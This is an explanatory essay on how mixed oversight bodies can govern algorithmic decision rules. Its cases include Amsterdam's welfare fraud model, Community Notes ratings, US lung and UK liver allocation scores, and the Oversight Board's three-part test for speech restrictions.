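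In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, with an employee checking its results. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely than others to be wrongly flagged and women 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. According to the city's platform, however, the model seemed to outperform the old method, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Neither comparison with the old method is firm because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. But Lighthouse Reports' finding on bias deserves more weight than the city's because it was based on results for each group.

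The alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council later backed his decision. According to the Pulitzer Center, the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council correctly warned that the model might discriminate, though it didn't predict against whom. It also asked whether the city should be doing this at all, which a bias test can't answer. The project's manager doubted that the council would ever have approved the model, and he may be right. But stopping Smart Check meant returning to caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old system discriminatory too. Affected people are well placed to give such warnings, but someone also has to compare the model's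 flaws with those of the practice it would replace.

### Letting stakeholders build the rule

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues went further than consultation in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors, such as shops, to organisations that feed people in need. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each delivery, and the closest one may not have the greatest need.

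Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations each helped to build the rule for allocating food. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A computer then inferred how much each factor mattered to that person. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and they chose whichever version represented them better.

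For every new donation, each person's model ranked the possible recipients. The researchers combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives points by position. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. The participants decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the charity's staff the most weight.

Lee and colleagues report that the resulting rule distributed food better than before and that participants thought the process fairer. The exercise also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding. OPTN later used a similar exercise to compare factors when it revised the lung score. The method suits disputes about how much each factor should count, when everyone accepts that some rule is needed. It would have done little for the Participation Council, which opposed using a fraud model at all.

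### Members of the public drawn by lot

Selection by lot is meant to bring in people who have no professional position or group interest to defend. Organisers usually invite many people, then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, ethnicity and similar characteristics. Because people who decline never enter the draw, the selection isn't purely random.

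NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 people in 2002. It selected volunteers to reflect the population and excluded health service workers. The members heard witnesses and debated questions of value, such as whether NICE should take a patient's age into account. The Council thought health should not be valued more at one age than another, but that age could count when it indicated how much a patient would benefit or what risks they faced. NICE adopted this position in its *Social Value Judgements* (2005).

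NICE didn't always follow the Council. In 2006 a majority of members supported a "rule of rescue", under which the health service would sometimes spend more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE declined to adopt one in the 2008 edition of *Social Value Judgements*, reasoning that it also had to consider present and future patients who couldn't be identified. That reasoning is defensible, and people could challenge it because NICE had published it.

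Citizens' juries do similar work over a few days and then disband. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Sabine van der Veer and colleagues organised two juries of 18 people, which each met for five days and considered four uses of AI. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in health care, but not in recruitment or criminal justice. The UK's data protection regulator had helped to commission the juries and drew on them for its guidance *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), in which it tells organisations to consider the context when deciding what to explain.

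Random selection is unlikely to include the people a decision affects if there are few of them. The United States has about 335 million people, and some 11,000 were waiting for a liver in 2022. A random draw of 30 residents would have about a one in a thousand chance of including even one of those patients. A body that reviews organ allocation therefore needs to find patients another way.

### Open participation and Community Notes

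Meta's Community Notes lets users attach context to other people's posts. It shows how an operator can hand judgements to a crowd, though it isn't an oversight body because contributors have no say over Meta's rules or decisions. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account more than six months old, and Meta admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list. They write notes and rate each other's, and Meta publishes a note only if enough contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

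Meta built its system on code published by X. In *Birdwatch*, named after an early version of X's programme, Stefan Wojcik and colleagues (2022) explain the calculation. The system predicts the rating that a person will give a note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

Predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + (*v* × *s*)

Here *m* is the average of all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater tends to be, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *s* is the note's slant. The system estimates all of these from past ratings alone. When *v* and *s* have the same sign, the rater tends to like the note because it suits their side. The remaining term, *h*, measures how helpful people find the note after adjusting for viewpoint. X normally publishes a note when *h* is at least 0.40.

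A majority can't publish a note just by outnumbering its opponents. Suppose, with invented figures, that *m* is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoints are either +1 or −1. One note gets a rating of 1 from all 800 people on one side and 0 from all 200 on the other. Its slant is 0.5 and its *h* is only 0.2, so it stays hidden even though 80% of raters liked it. A second note gets an average rating of 0.75 from each side. It has no slant and an *h* of 0.45, so the system publishes it.

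This protects a minority only if the system has identified the division that matters. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, points out that X's method places everyone on a single scale and that Meta has given no sign of doing otherwise. In a country divided by religion, language and caste as well as party, two large groups may disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a third, so a note expressing that prejudice would appear to have support across a divide.

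The Board also doubted that notes appear often or soon enough. Meta had given it only broad figures, in confidence, so it relied mostly on research about X. One study found that X published 8.3% of proposed notes, after an average of 26 hours, while 87.7% were still waiting for enough ratings. Another found an average delay of 65.7 hours after the original post. A third found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. Meta's own publication rate was about 6% in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*, and it published around 900 notes in the programme's first six months in the United States.

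This is partly deliberate, because a high bar keeps out partisan and badly sourced notes. The Board also cites research finding that the pooled judgements of ordinary people were nearly as accurate as those of professional fact-checkers. But a false rumour during a riot can do its damage within hours. The Board neither endorsed nor opposed expansion outside the United States. It advised Meta to keep the programme out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and initially out of those with a history of large disinformation networks. It also wanted repressive countries left out until Meta could show that it protected contributors' identities. Meta says in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm.

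### Do experts outargue lay members?

A common objection to lay members is that they make little difference when experts are involved. The experts know the vocabulary, choose what to present and can answer any question with a technicality, so the lay members end up approving what the experts want.

Two juries on the use of health records give this some support. In *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records for Research* (2018), Mary Tully and colleagues report that 17 of the 34 jurors became more willing to share records for public benefit, while two moved towards more control for patients. Researchers who use such records would have welcomed the shift. The count of changed opinions doesn't show whether the jurors learned something that gave them good reason to change their minds or deferred to the people who taught them.

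Other lay groups kept their own views. The Participation Council met three times with the developers and still said no. A majority of NICE's Citizens Council backed a rule of rescue that NICE rejected. Both groups lost because someone else had the final decision. The transplant representatives also blamed HRSA's treatment of them more than any failure to follow the discussion. These examples may mislead, though, because lay members who quietly defer leave no record of it.

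The right way to give lay members more influence depends on where they lose it. If they defer during discussion, they need training, allies and their own adviser. If they form a view and the operator ignores it, better training won't help, and they need votes or a right to a public answer.

### Rules for seats, pay and dissent

No experiment has identified the best mix of members, but the failures above suggest some limits on it. A body of 15 could have five experts, five people from the groups its decisions affect and five members of the public chosen by lot. No group would have a majority, and if one of the affected people left, the other four would still hold over a quarter of the seats. The operator's staff should attend meetings to answer questions but should not vote.

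Every subcommittee should include at least two affected or lay members, one more than OPTN requires. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, but did so far less often when even one other person dissented. A surgeon's forecast is harder to judge than the length of a line, so having an ally probably matters at least as much on a medical committee.

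Patient groups or a lottery among patients should fill the patients' seats, since hospitals voting on them may prefer people they find easy to work with. Pay also affects who can serve. OPTN relies on volunteers, and the nine patient and donor representatives elected in 2025 included a former chief executive, a former finance director at an insurer and a former mayor. People with these backgrounds may argue well with surgeons, but someone who loses wages for each day of meetings is less likely to stand. A body should pay lay members for preparation as well as meetings, and cover their travel and care costs. Renée DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis made a related complaint to the Oversight Board, calling the work of Community Notes contributors unpaid "data labor".

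Training should use real cases from the system under review to explain what the model predicts, what its threshold does and how measures of fairness can conflict. Lay members also need an analyst who doesn't work for the operator and can run tests at their request. Before the pilot began, members of the Participation Council could have asked such an analyst to compare wrongly flagged applicants by sex as well as nationality.

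Fixed terms of about three years, with a third of the seats changing each year, would give members time to learn without letting them stay indefinitely. OPTN replaced its whole board at once in 2025 to break with the past. In April 2026, the board extended its president's and vice president's terms by a year for continuity, as HRSA's *Announcing the 2026 OPTN Board Officer Election Dates* (2026) explains. Staggered terms would make it easier to avoid such extensions.

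Members should not work for the operator or its suppliers, or serve on their boards. They should declare other interests every year, as OPTN's volunteers do, and the declarations should be public. Patients will always have an interest in the allocation rule, which is why they have seats. The body should exclude people with financial or professional ties to the organisation under review, so a waiver for up to half of the patient representatives is too generous.

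When OPTN committees review a proposal jointly and can't agree, they are supposed to send the board a report of the disagreement. An oversight body that is divided on a ruling should likewise publish the minority's reasons. If a majority of the affected members oppose a system, the operator should have to answer them in writing before starting a live trial. Amsterdam's councillors learned of Smart Check only in the month the city planned to start the pilot, a year after the Participation Council had advised against it.

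## How can a body set and revise a rule for sharing scarce medical resources?

Once the members of a mixed body agree that urgency, survival and distance matter, they still have to turn these factors into numbers, test the numbers, and change them if they do harm. The committees behind American lung allocation and British liver allocation have both done this. The American committee began by asking people how much each factor should count, while the British committee chose a single goal and built a model to pursue it.

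### From circles to a weighted score

Until March 2023, donor lungs in the United States went first to compatible patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital, ranked by a medical score, and then to patients in wider circles. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) points out that a patient 248 miles away came ahead of a patient 252 miles away who had a higher score.

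OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee replaced the circles with the weighted sum described earlier, in which distance earns points like any other factor. The committee had to set weights for medical urgency, survival after a transplant, biology (blood type, height and antibodies that rule out many donors), being under 18, past organ donation, and distance, which OPTN calls "placement efficiency".

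OPTN first wanted to know what weights the old rules had implied. A research firm estimated them from records of past offers and put the weight on distance at 81%. Alcorn (2020) warns in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* that this figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic journeys, distance had far less weight, but still more than any other factor.

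### Turning comparisons into weights

To find out what weights people wanted, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, a method that Thomas Saaty developed for decisions with several goals. Most people would struggle to divide 100 points among six factors, so participants compare two at a time, for a total of 15 pairs. For each pair, they say which factor matters more and rate the difference from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme).

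To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only three factors, and a participant rates urgency 3 times as important as survival and 4 times as important as distance, and survival twice as important as distance. Each rating also sets the reverse comparison, so survival is a third as important as urgency.

| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
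| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.29 | 62.5% |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 23.8% |
| Distance | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 13.7% |

Dividing each cube root by their total, 3.66, gives the weights. Saaty's own version uses matrix algebra to find the weights (the table's principal eigenvector) and gives the same answer for three factors.

The method also checks whether a participant's answers fit together. Someone who thinks urgency 3 times as important as survival, and survival twice as important as distance, ought to think urgency 6 times as important as distance. This participant said 4. To measure the mismatch, an analyst multiplies each entry in a row by the weight of that column's factor, adds up the results and divides by the row's own weight. The average over all rows, λ, equals the number of factors, *n*, when the answers fit perfectly, and exceeds it when they don't. The consistency ratio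 is then

CR = (λ − *n*) / ((*n* − 1) × RI)

where RI is the average value of (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1) in tables filled with random answers, about 0.58 for three factors. Here λ is 3.018 and the ratio is about 0.02, well under Saaty's usual limit of 0.10. If the participant had instead rated distance twice as important as urgency, the ratio would be 0.63, and the organiser should ask them to look at their answers again. A low ratio shows only that a person's answers agree with each other. Somebody who cared about almost nothing except distance could pass easily.

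### Who took part in 2020

OPTN opened the exercise to anyone in the summer of 2020, and 196 people responded. They spent an average of eight minutes on it, or about half a minute per comparison. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of participants, patients 31%, and members of the general public 5%.

The patient group also included relatives and donors. According to the committee's minutes (OPTN, 2020), transplant recipients and their families made up two thirds of its 57 members. Only 17%, or about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. OPTN's staff replied that having informed participants matters more than having many. That is a fair defence of a small sample, but not of one that mostly leaves out people still waiting for a transplant.

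Someone also had to decide how to combine the answers. A simple average would give hospital staff the most influence, so Alcorn also gives a version that weights six groups equally. The community column below uses that version, in which roughly eight laboratory specialists have as much influence as all 57 patients.

| Factor | Community, 2020 | Committee, 2020 | Adopted in 2023 | After the November 2025 vote |
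|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18% | 27% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 10% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology | 18% | 19% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Under 18 | 22% | 26% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Earlier organ donor | 11% | 9% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Distance | 10% | 9% | 10% | 15% |

Alcorn's table lists the committee's weight for biology as 10%, but the committee's weights add up to 100% only if it is 19%. A weight of 19% also matches the split of 54% for equity and 46% for utility that Alcorn reports for the committee.

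The groups disagreed about how to weigh urgency against survival. The old medical score had given urgency twice the weight of survival, and the committee favoured giving it about three times the weight. Every community group gave survival at least 44% of the combined weight, and the general public gave it 64%. Someone at the committee's meeting suggested that participants had been thinking of long-term survival, although the question concerned only the first year after a transplant. One participant did comment that a year was "not long enough". The score that OPTN adopted in 2023 counts survival over five years and gives it the same weight as urgency, so its balance is closer to the community's than to the committee's.

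The committee did not adopt either set of weights unchanged. Its staff asked members to compare their own answers with the community's and gave them a tool that showed how different weights would reorder real lists of patients. The staff also planned to have members explain the strengths of views they disagreed with. Such an exercise is probably most useful for showing a committee where people disagree and giving it something specific to discuss.

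### Roth's objection, and what simulation could answer

In *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), the economist Alvin Roth called the method an orderly way of combining opinions, but worried that it can't account for how the factors affect transplant results or how they might change incentives for diagnosis and treatment. A participant who compares urgency with distance doesn't know how many people would die under either weighting. If a score gave points for a particular treatment, hospitals would have a reason to use that treatment more.

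OPTN had planned from the start to test possible weights by simulation, which deals with the part of the objection about results. Valapour and colleagues took the patients on the lung waiting list in 2018 and 2019 and simulated offers, acceptances and deaths under the old rules and under six sets of weights. They ran each simulation ten times. Under the old rules, 435 patients died waiting. The new weights gave these averages:

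| Simulated deaths on the waiting list | Distance 10% | Distance 15% | Distance 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency and survival weigh the same | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Urgency weighs twice as much as survival | 231 | 236 | 247 |

The number of transplants hardly changed, so the fall in deaths came from giving the lungs to different people. The table also shows that, with distance weighted at 10%, giving survival the same weight as urgency meant 29 more deaths on the waiting list over two years, but more transplants for the patients with the best prospects afterwards. When the committee chose equal weights, it knew roughly how many more deaths to expect, which participants in the 2020 exercise could not have known.

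Committees had generally picked weights, simulated them and tried again if they disliked the results. A team from MIT and UNOS, the network's contractor, instead used a program that starts with the results users want and searches for weights that would produce them (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023, *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*). In one demonstration, the team asked for the fewest possible deaths, a median journey of no more than 200 nautical miles, and at least as many transplants for young children as before. The program found weights that met both limits and reduced simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

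This approach suits a mixed body better than negotiating percentages, since patients and members of the public can judge a number of deaths or a child's chance of a transplant without knowing how the formula works. The program also helped the committee choose the weight for distance. Weights below about 10% made lungs travel further without saving many more lives, while weights above it increased deaths significantly. The committee chose 10%, close to what its members and the community had wanted in 2020.

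Papalexopoulos and colleagues assessed their own method, and their simulator used records from 2009 to 2011. However, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports more transplants and lower waiting-list mortality since 2023.

### Correcting a mistake about blood type

One of the simulations' predictions soon proved wrong. Valapour and colleagues had predicted that the new score would raise the transplant rate for patients with type O blood from 1.54 per patient-year to at least 1.84. These patients face more competition for organs because they generally need a type O donor, while type O organs can go to patients of any blood type. The committee had given blood type a weight of only 5%, partly because Papalexopoulos and colleagues had found that a much larger weight could widen the differences between blood groups.

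After the score took effect in March 2023, transplants for type O patients fell. OPTN found the problem in its three-month monitoring report, and the committee proposed a steeper scale that gave type O patients the full five points. The public had two weeks to comment. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) records that the board approved the change on 22 September and planned to introduce it five days later. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, 2025) reports that an error was later found in the simulation modelling. HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* shows that transplants for these patients rose after the change to the scale.

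The mistake lasted about six months. OPTN caught it because the simulation had predicted results for each blood type and the monitoring report counted transplants the same way. Without that prediction, the fall might have seemed due to chance.

### The dispute over distance

The incentive problem in Roth's objection caused more trouble. A ranking works only if the organisations that recover organs follow it. Sometimes they give an organ to a patient further down the list, for example because they fear that a series of refusals will leave it unusable. In October 2025, HRSA reported that these departures had become more common and that the rise coincided with the 2023 lung policy. HRSA wanted distance to count for more, reasoning that a list with fewer, closer hospitals at the top would be easier to follow.

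A small change in the weights can reorder patients. Suppose Carla is sicker than Dev but further from the donor hospital. The table uses invented ratings and omits the three factors on which they are equal.

| | Carla's rating | Dev's rating | Carla's points, 2023 weights | Dev's points, 2023 weights | Carla's points, new weights | Dev's points, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 40% | 20% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
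| Survival | 60% | 60% | 15.0 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Distance | 30% | 75% | 3.0 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| Total | | | 28.0 | 27.5 | 28.1 | 30.1 |

Carla ranks first under the 2023 weights and Dev under the new ones, although nothing about either patient has changed. Carla's greater urgency had given her a 5-point advantage, just enough to outweigh Dev's 4.5-point advantage on distance. The new weights cut her advantage to 4.7 points and raise his to almost 7.

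According to OPTN (2025), the chair of the lung committee repeated at its meeting on 13 November 2025 that the committee would not endorse any policy that increased deaths on the waiting list. A HRSA representative answered that the aim was to make the policy comply with federal transplant law, and that the committee could adjust the score afterwards. When a member asked whether anyone could model the effect on compliance, an attendee said no, because human behaviour was too unpredictable.

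The committee saw new simulations four days later. With distance at 15% and a steeper scale, the typical number of hospitals among the first 25 patients on a list fell from 16 to 14, and lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less. Deaths rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Children and the shortest patients, who are mostly women, seemed likely to get slightly fewer transplants. One member pointed out that hospitals have an hour to respond at first and then half an hour for each patient. Working through the first 20 patients could therefore take 11 hours, even if the hospitals were close together.

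Twelve members voted to leave the weight unchanged and keep monitoring the figures. When asked which option they would pick if they had to choose, nine picked the 15% weight and three abstained (minutes in OPTN, 2025). On 20 November the board adopted the 15% weight through an emergency procedure, which allowed public comment only afterwards. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the new weights apply to everyone on the waiting list.

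HRSA argued from fairness as well as efficiency. A score can't protect anyone if organs bypass the list, and by HRSA's count such departures had affected about 90% of waiting patients. The agency also said that legal claims were using up money meant for patients. It expected data on the results after about two months. When a committee member asked about reversing the change if it harmed a group of patients, an attendee said this would be possible. But a representative of the national transplant registry warned that too few patients die on the lung list to show a significant difference so quickly. Patients might also wait longer and be much sicker by the time of their transplant, which a count of deaths wouldn't show.

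ISHLT (2026), an international society of heart and lung transplant professionals, argues that the problem had mostly gone away before the vote, since departures from the lung list had returned to their pre-2023 level. Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) objects that the board overrode the committee and endangered patients who are hard to match. Comments on OPTN's proposal closed on 3 July 2026. In their comments, two organ recovery organisations, which work with the list every day, accepted that the board was entitled to make the final decision but wanted it to explain why it had rejected the committee's advice.

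Based on the minutes, the committee had the stronger case. The simulations predicted a small gain in convenience and a possible small loss of life, and nobody could estimate how many more organs would go to the right patient. The board could reasonably have decided that an orderly list was worth some risk. But that was a judgement about values, and the publicity condition in accountability for reasonableness would have required the board to explain it.

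### One goal for British livers

The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme began in 2018. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the NHS considered three goals. Giving each liver to the sickest patient would keep deaths on the waiting list as low as possible, but some of the sickest die soon after surgery. Choosing the patient likely to live longest afterwards would get the most use out of each liver, but would leave sicker people to die. The NHS chose the third goal, benefit, which favours whoever would gain the most life from the transplant.

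Many countries avoid allocating organs by expected survival after a transplant because it is hard to predict, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. British planners first used a simulation to compare models based on need, utility and benefit with the existing system. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that the benefit model reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population.

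The scheme carries out this goal through the Transplant Benefit Score:

Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The computer recalculates the score for every liver, because donors differ too. The score doesn't weight urgency and survival after surgery separately, so a day of life counts the same in either half of the subtraction. It doesn't cover the roughly half of donated livers that come from people who died after their heart stopped. These go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

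Deaths on the waiting list fell in the short term after the scheme began, and death rates became more equal across ages. Liver allocation also shifted from younger patients to older ones.

### Why the score favoured older patients

A modelling study published in 2024 examined this shift. The researchers took test results from 1,808 patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, filled in the remaining details with representative synthetic data, and calculated each patient's benefit score.

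| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD, a British blood-test score) | 56 | 56 |
| Expected days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Expected days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups had equally severe disease by the British, European and American measures, yet the older patients' median score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely before their disease was severe enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become critically ill to score that high.

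Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant hardly differs, because the score stops counting after five years (1,826 days) and both groups are close to that limit. For example, an invented patient, Erin, is 35 and would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one. Another, Frank, is 65 and would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one. Over their whole lives, Erin would gain 27 years and Frank 11. Within five years, Erin gains 2 and Frank gains 4, so Frank gets the liver.

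Waiting-list records may also distort the predictions. Statisticians use these records to predict survival without a transplant, but many of the sickest patients leave the list because they receive a liver. If doctors used to transplant younger patients quickly once they deteriorated, the records would contain few deaths among young people with advanced disease. A model fitted to those records would underestimate the risk of waiting for these patients. The researchers cited limited follow-up and biases in waiting-list data as reasons to doubt the predictions, though they could not show how much of the gap either explained.

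Some of the gap may be real, because the severity scores don't count age, and a 65-year-old may well die sooner than a 35-year-old with identical blood tests. If so, the scheme corrected an earlier disadvantage for older patients, a view that the more equal death rates support. The ceiling is harder to defend. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared life expectancy with and without a transplant over a much longer period. The gain was 6.4 years for patients aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those aged 70 or more. The comparison is imperfect because doctors don't choose transplant recipients at random, but it suggests that the strong preference for older patients depends heavily on how many years the scheme counts.

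### Reviewing the liver scheme

A group of liver doctors had monitored the scheme since its launch, and the NHS had gathered comments from patients and staff. Some comments were favourable, but concerns led to a formal review of whether to keep or change the scheme. The review covered both the scheme's goal and how well the scheme met it. The British Liver Trust helped run a survey of transplant recipients, people on the waiting list and their families. Before answering, respondents could read a plain account of the arguments for and against each goal.

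British patients could say that the scheme was pursuing the wrong goal, whereas participants in the American exercise compared factors that a committee had already selected. But people who had died waiting couldn't answer, and people who had received a liver had less reason to complain. So a survey like this can collect objections to the goal, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many people share them.

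The review was due to produce its final report by summer 2025. Its recommendations were to go to the medical director and senior management of NHSBT, who make the final decisions. There were several possible remedies for the age effect, each with a drawback. Counting ten years instead of five would credit younger patients with more of what they stand to gain, but it requires longer records, and medical care will have changed since the earliest of them. A minimum level of severity would stop a patient with mild disease from being ranked above someone who is critically ill, but it would reduce the total years gained. Ranking by need alone would remove the age effect, but it would also defeat the purpose of the scheme.

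Choosing among these is partly a judgement about age. The liver score formally follows the NICE Citizens Council's principle, because it uses age only to predict benefit. But it counts benefit only over five years, so it leaves out most of what a young patient gains.

### Exceptions for individual patients

When the British formula is wrong about a patient, a transplant centre can appeal to the National Appeals Panel, much as American doctors can appeal to the Lung Review Board.

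An American exception replaces part of the calculation. A patient to whom the board granted 80% of the urgency points received 20 of the 25 available under the 2023 weights and now receives 18.9. OPTN kept the approved percentages when it changed the weights, so patients with exceptions didn't have to apply again, but they lost urgency points along with everyone else.

The British scheme has a group rule for some patients whom its survival models don't suit. For those with "variant syndromes", liver problems outside the usual categories of chronic disease and cancer, it considers how long they have waited. This treats patients with the same problem alike, whereas the outcome of an individual appeal depends heavily on whether the patient's doctor knows the procedure and has time to write a persuasive application.

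Exceptions are a poor way to fix a fault in a rule that affects thousands of patients. If every younger liver patient with a low score appealed, a panel would in effect be writing a new allocation rule one case at a time, without hearing from the patients it moved down the list. A panel should publish how many requests it receives, what kinds of patient they concern and how many it grants. When many requests are made for the same reason, the body that sets the rule should review it.

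### Dividing the work between members and specialists

Most steps in setting a rule involve both a question about values and a question of fact. A mixed body should answer the value questions (middle column below) and leave the factual ones (right column) to people with the training and the data.

| Step | For the mixed body | For specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Should need, usefulness or benefit come first? | Who would gain and lose under each goal? |
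| Choosing the facts that count | Is this a fair reason to rank one person above another? | Does it make the predictions more accurate? |
| Choosing the time limit | How many future years of life should count? | How far ahead can the records support a prediction? |
| Setting weights | How many deaths would justify shorter journeys or better access for children? | Which weights would produce those results? |
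| Granting exceptions | What kinds of hardship deserve one? | Is this patient at greater risk than the score indicates? |
| Revising the rule | Which results, for which groups, should reopen it? | Is a change in the results larger than chance would explain? |

Value choices are easy to miss when they are presented as technical findings. The lung committee chose a 10% weight based on a graph showing where deaths began to climb faster. Stopping there, though it seems sensible, assumes that people wouldn't accept even longer journeys to save a few more lives. In the British liver score, the five-year limit does more than any stated policy to decide between a patient of 35 and one of 65, though it may look like a property of the data. Specialists who present a model should list such choices and show the results of at least one alternative. For the liver score, that would have meant a table of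 offers by age under a five-year limit and a ten-year limit.

A body can also make its own mistakes easier to find. Before a rule takes effect, the body should publish the expected number of transplants and deaths for each age group, sex and blood type, and say how large a difference from this forecast will trigger a review. A second team should repeat the simulation from the same data, since nobody who relied on the blood-type prediction caught the error behind it. The monitoring reports should use the same categories as the forecast. Deaths may be too rare to test the forecast within a few months, so the reports should also track how ill patients are when they receive an organ.

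## How can a body weigh free speech against harm?

To weigh speech against harm, Meta's Oversight Board borrows the test from human rights law that UN bodies use to judge governments that restrict speech. It does this because nobody can predict what a rumour about a vaccine will do, or what readers lose when a platform removes a post, as precisely as analysts can forecast deaths for a transplant committee that is choosing between rules.

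### The three-part test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information of every kind. Its third paragraph lets a state restrict this freedom only if the restriction is set out in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate.

Legality requires a rule that people can find and that is clear enough for them to tell what they may say. The rule must also limit the discretion of those who enforce it.

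A legitimate aim is one that the treaty lists: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Preventing people from being misled isn't on the list, and the Oversight Board has held that it can't justify a restriction by itself.

A restriction on speech is necessary and proportionate only if it can reduce the harm and no milder measure would work as well. The harm must also be serious enough to justify the loss of speech.

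Suppose a platform bans posts that recommend drinking bleach to cure COVID-19. The ban is easy to understand and protects health. A warning label might not stop a frightened person, and removing the posts loses little of value. A ban on posts that "undermine confidence in vaccines" has the same aim, but it would probably fail on legality, because nobody could be sure what it covers, and on proportionality, because it would catch accurate reports of side effects.

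### Applying a test for governments to a company

The treaty binds states, so Meta has no duties under it. But in March 2021 Meta committed to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework under which companies should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm they contribute to. The Board uses the three-part test to work out what that commitment means for speech. The Oversight Board said in *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, its 2023 opinion on Meta's pandemic rules, that Meta owes a reasoned explanation where its rules fall short of the standard for a state.

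One might object that the test was made for governments, which can jail people for what they say, while a platform can only refuse to carry it. Platforms also have house rules that few people would accept as laws, such as Meta's general ban on nudity. Many of these rules would fail if the Board applied the test strictly, but a test loose enough for them to pass would restrain very little.

A court usually examines one law and one speaker, but a platform enforces its rules through classifiers that handle enormous numbers of posts, removing some that are permitted and missing some that are prohibited. Even if a rule is clear, well aimed and proportionate, most of the posts a classifier removes under it could be permitted.

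The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* quotes the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert, who accepts that companies don't have governments' obligations but argues that their influence requires them to address the same questions. Companies also have some tools that states lack, such as labelling a post, showing it to fewer people or putting a warning in front of it, so a body looking for a gentler measure has more options than a criminal court does.

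This is a good answer for Meta, which made the commitment voluntarily and can still defend a house rule by explaining it. It would be less persuasive against a company that had promised nothing. It also doesn't address classifier errors, a problem the Board encountered when it reviewed Meta's COVID-19 rules.

### What Meta asked about COVID-19

Meta began removing false claims about COVID-19 in January 2020, and by 2022 it had a list of about 80. They included claims that vaccines make people magnetic and that nobody had died of the disease. A claim qualified for removal if there was a public health emergency, the claim was false, and it was likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm. Meta relied on public health authorities to judge whether a claim was false and likely to contribute to that risk. It made exceptions for jokes, political opinions, questions and accounts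 of a named person's experience.

In June 2022, Meta asked the Board whether to keep removing these claims or to use labels, fact-checks or demotion, which means ranking a post lower so that fewer people see it (Meta, 2022). Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, explained the request in *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies* (Clegg, 2022). Meta pointed out that reliable information had become easier to find, that vaccines and newer variants had made the disease less deadly, and that some health authorities saw the pandemic easing. It also acknowledged that 80% of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, compared with 13% in low-income countries.

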